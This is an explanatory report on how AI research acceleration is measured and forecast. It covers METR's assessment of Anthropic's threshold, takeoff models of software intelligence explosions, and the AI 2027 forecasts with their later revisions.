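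| METR's overall judgment, with evidence it can't publish | about 2 | On the line |

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The bell-curve projections of US deaths left out a similar source of uncertainty. When METR varied its assumption about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't be used to choose among them.

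The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in pace. The newest internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. The ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

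Readers can't settle these questions for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason if one believes that faster AI research is dangerous, but the public then has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence. The conclusion is more credible than Anthropic's word alone because METR had sole control of it.

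### Why the answer depends on the specification

METR's figure of 1.9 uses a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. Suppose, hypothetically, that an index rose 26 points in the past year, after rising 13 points a year before that. Progress has doubled relative to the preceding period. But if the index rose 16 points a year during an earlier stretch without AI's help, the ratio against that stretch is only 1.6, which does not meet the threshold. METR also warns that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may have exaggerated the later speed-up.

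The scale of the index causes a deeper problem. Indexes of this kind use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the chance that a model with ability A solves a task of difficulty B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − B)))

where s measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Nobody observes A or B directly. The analyst infers both from the test results, with assumptions about how difficulty is spread, and those assumptions determine how far apart the best models end up. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130. Progress went from 10 points a year to 20, so it doubled. If another analyst takes logarithms of the same scores, the models stay in the same order but the speed-up falls to 1.75. A statement that progress has doubled means little until people agree on the scale.

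Compute has a unit that everyone can count, so errors in measuring it do less harm than errors in estimating Anthropic's speed-up. Because models range from below 10^23 FLOP to above 10^26, the EU's 30 percent tolerance affects only those close to the threshold. The plausible values for Anthropic's speed-up run from about 1 to 3, with the threshold in the middle, so a 30 percent error is often enough to change whether the speed-up crosses it.

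Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether to count only AI's contribution to the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. A strict rule that counted only AI's contribution would not have been triggered, but Anthropic's looser rule, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, could be.

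Staff surveys and counts of code cannot replace the index either. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, infers from this that researchers' output had more than doubled. Both figures concern researchers' work, which is only one input to progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that overall progress would double only if researchers worked perhaps ten times faster, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and counting one missing answer as a "no".

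### Who decides that the line has been crossed?

In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the unredacted report. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the redacted evidence, read the October findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

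On 9 November Anthropic published a document stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models.

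There is a good case for letting expectations count, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admits that it has missed such an acceleration before. But a trigger based on expectations depends on forecasts, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't name those models or give the size of the acceleration Anthropic expects. Forecasters nonetheless treated METR's estimate as a reason to expect automated AI research sooner.

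Anthropic also has incentives both for and against declaring the threshold met. Doing so commits it to extra safety work and invites scrutiny, but investors reading a prospectus might welcome the news that research is speeding up. Compute thresholds leave less room for this kind of judgment, since a regulator can check a FLOP count against chip records without forecasting anything.

A regulator adopting Anthropic's trigger could leave less room for choice in how it is applied by fixing the index, the baseline period and the set of models before seeing the results. Epoch AI's test for acceleration would also help. It fits eight curve shapes to four versions of the data. One version corrects for more frequent releases, because they can look like faster progress. If the versions gave different results, a rule could require the precautions when most of them passed the threshold, or when any did,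 depending on how burdensome the precautions were.

Even a well-specified index will become less informative over time. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models already solve most of the tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In its policy, Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder precautions as one remedy. A regulator could use training compute for some of these thresholds and require companies that exceed them to let outside evaluators see the data that METR saw.

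## What do models of AI takeoff show, and what do they assume?

Anthropic's threshold is met when the pace of AI progress doubles. After that, the pace might stay at its new level, or AI might keep raising it even if the company added no more staff or chips. Researchers build takeoff models to find out what would determine which outcome occurs.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because ideas may get harder to find and research may run short of something that AI can't supply. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones built a growth model in which ideas get harder to find, and Tom Davidson adapted this kind of model to AI in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy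 (now Coefficient Giving). In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) studied how far an intelligence explosion could go through better software alone.

### When does progress speed itself up?

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the mechanism with a toy example. One AI system does all of a lab's research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the lab knows how to run the system on half the computing power, so the same chips can hold two copies. Later discoveries are harder. If the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the third takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies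 finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

Jones's equation makes this general:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ

A is the quality of the software, R is the current research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ measures how past progress affects new progress. If R is fixed, the growth rate of A rises only if φ is above one. Economists have found it well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors. But if AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

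dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λ)

The new exponent, φ + λ, is the total elasticity of new progress to existing progress, meaning the percentage by which new progress rises when A is one percent higher. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). If φ + λ is above one, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it is below one, the growth rate falls.

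Davidson expresses the same condition through the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. In Jones's terms, r is λ/(1 − φ), so if φ is below one, r is above one whenever φ + λ is.

Suppose AI researchers can work in parallel without duplicating work, so that λ is 1. If r is 1.2, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, for software to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes about 11 percent less time (1.78/2 = 0.89). If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the last and about 19 percent more time.

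If the first doubling took a month and r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. That can't happen, so r would eventually have to fall. Eth and Davidson expect r to reach zero at the physical limits of the hardware.

The condition shows whether progress is speeding up, but not how fast progress is. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.9 and the first doubling took three days, software would double about 30 times in the first year. If r were 1.2 but the first doubling took six months, it would double only about twice. Governments would find the first case far harder to handle, even though it counts as a "fizzle" and the second as an explosion.

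People's reactions could also change the result. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might restrict AI research when progress seems too fast and loosen the restrictions when it seems too slow. This would keep progress roughly exponential, much as people's reactions to COVID-19 often kept its reproduction number near one.

### What the returns have been so far

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates for several fields.

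| Field | Central estimate of r | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% more |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% less |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% less |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% less |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% less |

(The last column assumes that AI does all the research, with no duplication, and that r stays constant.)

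Image recognition is the field closest to today's leading AI systems, and its estimate of r has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their own guess to between 1 and 4, because the estimates leave out improvements made after training and new abilities that don't come from efficiency. They also guess that each of these might double r.

All the estimates of r come from periods when computing power was growing fast. If more powerful chips helped researchers find better algorithms, some of the progress counted as the researchers' was due to hardware, and r would be lower with hardware held fixed. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Eth and Davidson concede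 that experiments on small models may stop being informative once the best models are much larger.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power in experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a lab gained 100 times as many AI researchers but no more computers, and both inputs had equal weight. If σ were 2, its research effort would rise about 30-fold. If σ were 0.5, its research effort would not quite double, no matter how many more researchers it added.

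The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above one, software progress speeds itself up when φ + λ is above one, as in the simple model. If σ is below one, φ alone has to be above one. With φ that high, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they studied how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the labs bought much more of it per employee. Fitting the simplest equation to these data gave σ = 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible.

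Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As the best models get bigger, useful experiments probably have to get bigger too, so the second equation uses the number of experiments near the scale of the best model instead of raw compute. From the same 27 observations, they estimated σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

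A made-up example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a lab's staff grows tenfold, and both its research compute and its largest training run grow a thousandfold. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in price, so the elasticity is 2 (log 100 / log 10). But an experiment at the scale of the largest model now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so even with cheaper compute it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The lab can run the same number of these experiments as before, but it has ten times as many staff. Experiments per employee have fallen tenfold after a 100-fold rise in price, so the elasticity is 0.5 (log 10 / log 100).

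This is structural uncertainty of the kind the reservoir council faced. The first estimate has a standard error of only 0.34, so on its own it would make the question look nearly settled. Collecting a few more years of the same data wouldn't help much, because the data imply different things under the two equations.

Both equations are open to doubt. If the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but it did. The second depends on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute that year as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over the decade, but in that case the second estimate could be badly wrong.

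### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, avoid choosing an equation for how staff and compute combine. They ask only how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. Progress in algorithms then speeds itself up if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about seven points when its training compute triples. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which makes the last term about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15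 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the middle term. Their rough estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold.

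They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below 15 percent. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so the latest point could be worth much more than the average.

The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary. Cunningham and colleagues list one of tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model, which puts the return to research at about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent a point. The same 9 percent would then exceed it. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year, which covers only the first stage of training, raises the threshold to about 18 percent. The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which published growth rate one uses.

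METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast doesn't show whether the condition is met either. A company can speed up while it adds staff and chips and gives more work to AI, but the condition concerns what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

### Narrow progress and growth spurts

An acceleration in AI progress might not reach the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which make it useful for other work. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. They expect AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and more slowly at messier work. Governments that waited for a jump in economic growth could therefore miss the acceleration. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because a computer can easily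 check whether a hacking attempt has worked, so AI could improve quickly at hacking too.

An acceleration could also be short. Suppose half the computing power a model needs goes to a process that AI can make more efficient and half to one that it can't. Even if AI cut the first half to nothing, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It would look just like the start of an explosion, so a company's rapid progress over a few months is weak evidence about how fast it will progress over the following year.

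Companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving
- how much of their research budget goes on staff, data, experiments and running AI for research
- how many researchers and engineers they employ, by seniority
- what share of their technical advances AI produced

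Whitfill and Wu suggest that a company could measure σ by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but about the question that Whitfill and Wu couldn't answer with their data.

### More capable AI or cheaper AI

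In Davidson's model, reducing the compute needed to run an AI researcher counts the same as making it more capable. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is a mistake, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, while capability gains alone force the lab to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

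Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans.

| Kind of progress | Best estimate of returns | 95 percent range | Share of simulations above one |
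|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both together (the lower of the two) | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The 49 percent figure is the share of Tadepalli's 200,000 Monte Carlo simulations in which both returns were above one. Tadepalli says it isn't the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and all the simulations use the same equations, which leave out the compute needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's results suggest that this omission could change the answer.

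The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency returns, which range from about 0.1 to about 1.4. The highest comes from the falling price of running AI models.

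Tadepalli suggests that a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency progress, and calculates that it would have to lower the returns by only about 6 percent if the best estimate of them is correct. A government shouldn't rely on that number, because the required reduction ranges from nothing, if the true returns are at the bottom of the estimated range, to 60 percent, if they are at the top. The government would also need a way to restrict improvements in software, which are much harder to observe than chips.

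### GATE and the wider economy

The models above mostly hold the amount of hardware fixed. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds an economic loop, in which AI raises output and society spends part of the gain on more chips and research. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model.

GATE has three parts. The first turns investment in chips and research into effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. The second turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The third calculates how this automation changes output, consumption and investment, and the new level of investment feeds back into the first part. Users can add uncertainty about how much compute automation takes. They can also model society investing too little in research because the benefits spread beyond whoever pays for it.

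Users of Epoch AI's GATE model can change its inputs on a website and see the results immediately. The inputs include the compute needed to automate all work, the returns to hardware and software research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, how easily one kind of work can replace another, and the discount rate. Epoch AI says the model's main purpose is to let users simulate the economy under many different assumptions, and presents it as a tool for exploring scenarios and structuring debate. It also says that varying the parameters can't fully address the limits of the model's structure.

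Like DICE, GATE searches for the investment path that maximizes discounted consumption, but it has no damage function for harm caused by AI. Users can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation, and the model will calculate how much automation and consumption the cap delays. Because the model leaves out the benefit of preventing accidents, a safety rule will almost always appear to have only downsides.

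Epoch AI also lists omissions that bias GATE's results in different directions, so the results can't serve as an upper or lower bound. Leaving out shortages of training data could make automation come too early in the model, and leaving out AI's contribution to research in other fields could make its economic effects too small. A single planner makes all the investment decisions, so GATE can't represent companies that race one another or hold back a product.

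The takeoff models aren't independent of one another, either. Tadepalli took the baseline value for how easily one research task can replace another from GATE. Tadepalli's model and the one by Cunningham and colleagues both build on Jones's equation and use the same 2024 study of algorithmic progress. If the models agree on a result, it may be because they share these sources.

### How soon and how large?

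There is better evidence on whether AI progress speeds itself up than on when the speed-up starts or how far it goes. In a 2023 report, Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do them all. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his model's median estimate of the time between the two was three years.

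That result depends heavily on the guess of 10,000. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as in recent estimates, effective compute will grow 12- to 15-fold a year and close the gap in about three and a half years, even if AI does nothing to speed up its own development. At that pace, a gap of 100 would take less than two years to close, and a gap of a million more than five. Nobody has measured the gap, because AI that can do every cognitive task doesn't exist yet.

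The size of an explosion depends on how much better software can get before it reaches its limits. Eth and Davidson argue that it can still improve a lot. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI systems of early 2025 used nearly 100 times that in training. Matching the brain's efficiency would allow only six or seven doublings, though, and nobody knows how far software could surpass it. If the limit were a millionfold improvement, software efficiency could double about 20 times.

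Davidson and Houlden based their range for this limit on interviews about how far software could surpass the brain. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

A government can act on the possibility of a software explosion without knowing when it would happen or how large it would be. Eth and Davidson want continuous monitoring of companies' research progress and tests of the strongest systems the companies use internally, including unreleased ones, because an explosion would make compute thresholds outdated much faster than ordinary progress does.

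## How well have model-based forecasts of AI progress done?

Takeoff models describe what might happen once AI does most AI research. Timeline models try to predict when that will happen, and people can check them sooner because they also predict how capable each year's AI systems will be. Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting nonprofit, has published its models and its reasons for each change of mind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, is a month-by-month scenario in which a leading company automates its coding in early 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. A technical supplement explained the modelling behind the dates.

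### A curve that reaches infinity

The supplement forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon. The forecasters used a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50, which put the horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025. They estimated it was doubling every 4.5 months. METR's own estimates were seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for 2024–2025.

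They also had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose ten years of human work, and a colleague chose a month and a half. If the doubling time is fixed, the rest of the calculation is the same as for the reservoir weed. But the forecasters gave about 45 percent of their probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6.

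The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, worked out what this implies. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029. Changing the starting horizon or the target can't postpone that date, because neither appears in the sum.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Time if each takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
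|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes | a trillion years of work | 53 | 238 months | just under 45 months |
| 1 nanosecond | a trillion years of work | 93 | 416 months | just under 45 months |

(These figures assume 2,000 hours of work a year and leave out any speed-up from AI. The 45 months in the first row is a coincidence.)

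A Reddit user tried something similar with the published code. Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds left the most likely arrival date in mid-2026.

An unrealistic equation can still work over a short period, as Levins said of exponential growth. But the forecast then depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With a 5 percent reduction, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and with 15 percent, after 30. The forecasters varied the doubling time in their simulations, but at first they kept the 10 percent fixed and offered little evidence for it.

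METR's data couldn't determine which curve to use for forecasting. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument about which data to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

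### The mistakes the forecasters accepted

Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces most of this discrepancy to a bug in the code that phased in AI's help with research. Fixing the bug moved the model's median date nine months later.

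The forecasters had offered rewards for finding errors, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's settings, the corrections together moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

They also admitted that they had presented some of their work misleadingly. They had widely shared a graph that didn't come from their model. For their second, more complex method, they had shown a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulations instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment.

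They kept the superexponential curve. They argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. They also argued that very long tasks draw on similar skills, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. These are reasons to expect the doublings to speed up eventually, but they don't show that the speed-up began in 2025 or that 10 percent is the right amount. On the model's curve, AI would go from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, and titotal couldn't see what would cause such a jump.

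The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. According to titotal, physicists expect a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to data before they base decisions on it, and this one had neither. He recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" instead. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that publishing lets others see the reasoning and improve on it. Forecasters can also check a model's predictions for the next year or two, and so can learn that they are wrong before the main event they are forecasting. The project agreed that plans should be robust, but thought that they had to cover the possibility of very fast AI progress. For example, someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that it won't transform legal work for a long time.

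One reader admired the critique but thought titotal was worrying about the wrong people, since far more people were doing nothing about AI than were overreacting to it. In the reader's view, those who had acted on the forecast had mostly done things like saving less for a few years. There may be no policy plan that suits every timeline, because someone who expects human-level AI within three years should try to influence the current government, whereas someone who expects it in thirty should build up expertise. The reader acknowledged that a false alarm could damage advocates' credibility. The argument therefore depends on comparing the harm from acting needlessly with the harm from failing to act, as the reservoir council did, and it doesn't support the model's dates. A 30 percent chance can be enough to justify a modest precaution.

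### The most likely year and the median

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

The title of AI 2027 led many readers to think Kokotajlo and colleagues expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives 5 percent to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 10 percent to 2029, and spreads the other half over later decades. The most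 likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 75 percent chance that superhuman AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027.

The story as a whole was much less likely to come true than its date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story, because any specific guess about such goals is unlikely to be right. *AI 2027* was a scenario, but it was also presented as a "best guess", which made it even easier to mistake for a forecast than the 510,000 deaths in Report 9.

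### Longer, then shorter

The forecasters replaced their model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. The old model had forecast one in January 2027 with the superexponential curve and September 2028 with the exponential one, so the new date was about three to five years later.

About two years of the five-year difference came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before it fully automates coding. Part of that change came from fixing the bug, and part from accounting for how software improvements get harder to find, which the old model had left out. Including the computing power needed for experiments added about a year, and so did slower projected growth in computing power and staff. New parameter estimates added the last year, and METR's newer measurements accounted for about seven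 months of it. Most of the revision therefore came from changes to the model rather than from developments in AI since April.

The new model still relied on METR's time horizon, which made Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, "quite nervous". Nobody knew whether full automation of coding required a horizon of one month or a hundred years. When he replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one, his forecast moved from 2029 to 2034, but assuming a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. The measurements also had flaws. METR had tended to use more skilled people for the longer tasks, and its curve-fitting method can give an AI system a shorter horizon when the system improves on some tasks.

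The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The table gives medians for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones.

| Forecast as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Growing from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this second revision alone brought the date forward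 by roughly six months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of setting the date. One extended the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If an uplift of 1 means no help, the extra help is the uplift minus 1, and they assumed that this doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

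5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The target is less arbitrary than a time horizon, but the starting value is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR experiment, would delay it to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo's estimates gave similar dates whether he used time horizons, uplift or revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the parameters for all three methods. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged they might still have leaned toward their existing views.

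### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress there to 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

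On 10 November all the forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

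| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each capability point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
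| Davidson's toy model, if a software explosion happens | some time in 2027 |
| The full AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 |

The team kept only the full model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. These gave an earlier date than the extrapolations, partly because the full model lets automation speed up further progress. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

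The filtered result deserves less trust than the size of the model suggests. The filter keeps only unusual simulations, because even the most aggressive settings rarely produced a speed-up of 1.7. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs would reach that level. The simulations it keeps also use the same equations as the ones it discards, so filtering can't remove the error if the equations caused it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

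The simple extrapolations are easier to check, and they make an early date plausible without assuming any further acceleration. But several of them rely on data from Anthropic, and the dates they give would all be too early if Anthropic's progress in 2026 turned out to be a temporary spurt.

Critics had said the first model predicted progress that was too fast, but the revised model now seemed too slow. In December 2025 the team had lowered its estimate of AI's early contribution to research, which accounted for two years of the delay in predicted progress. By November 2026 the actual contribution was larger than was likely under the revised model.

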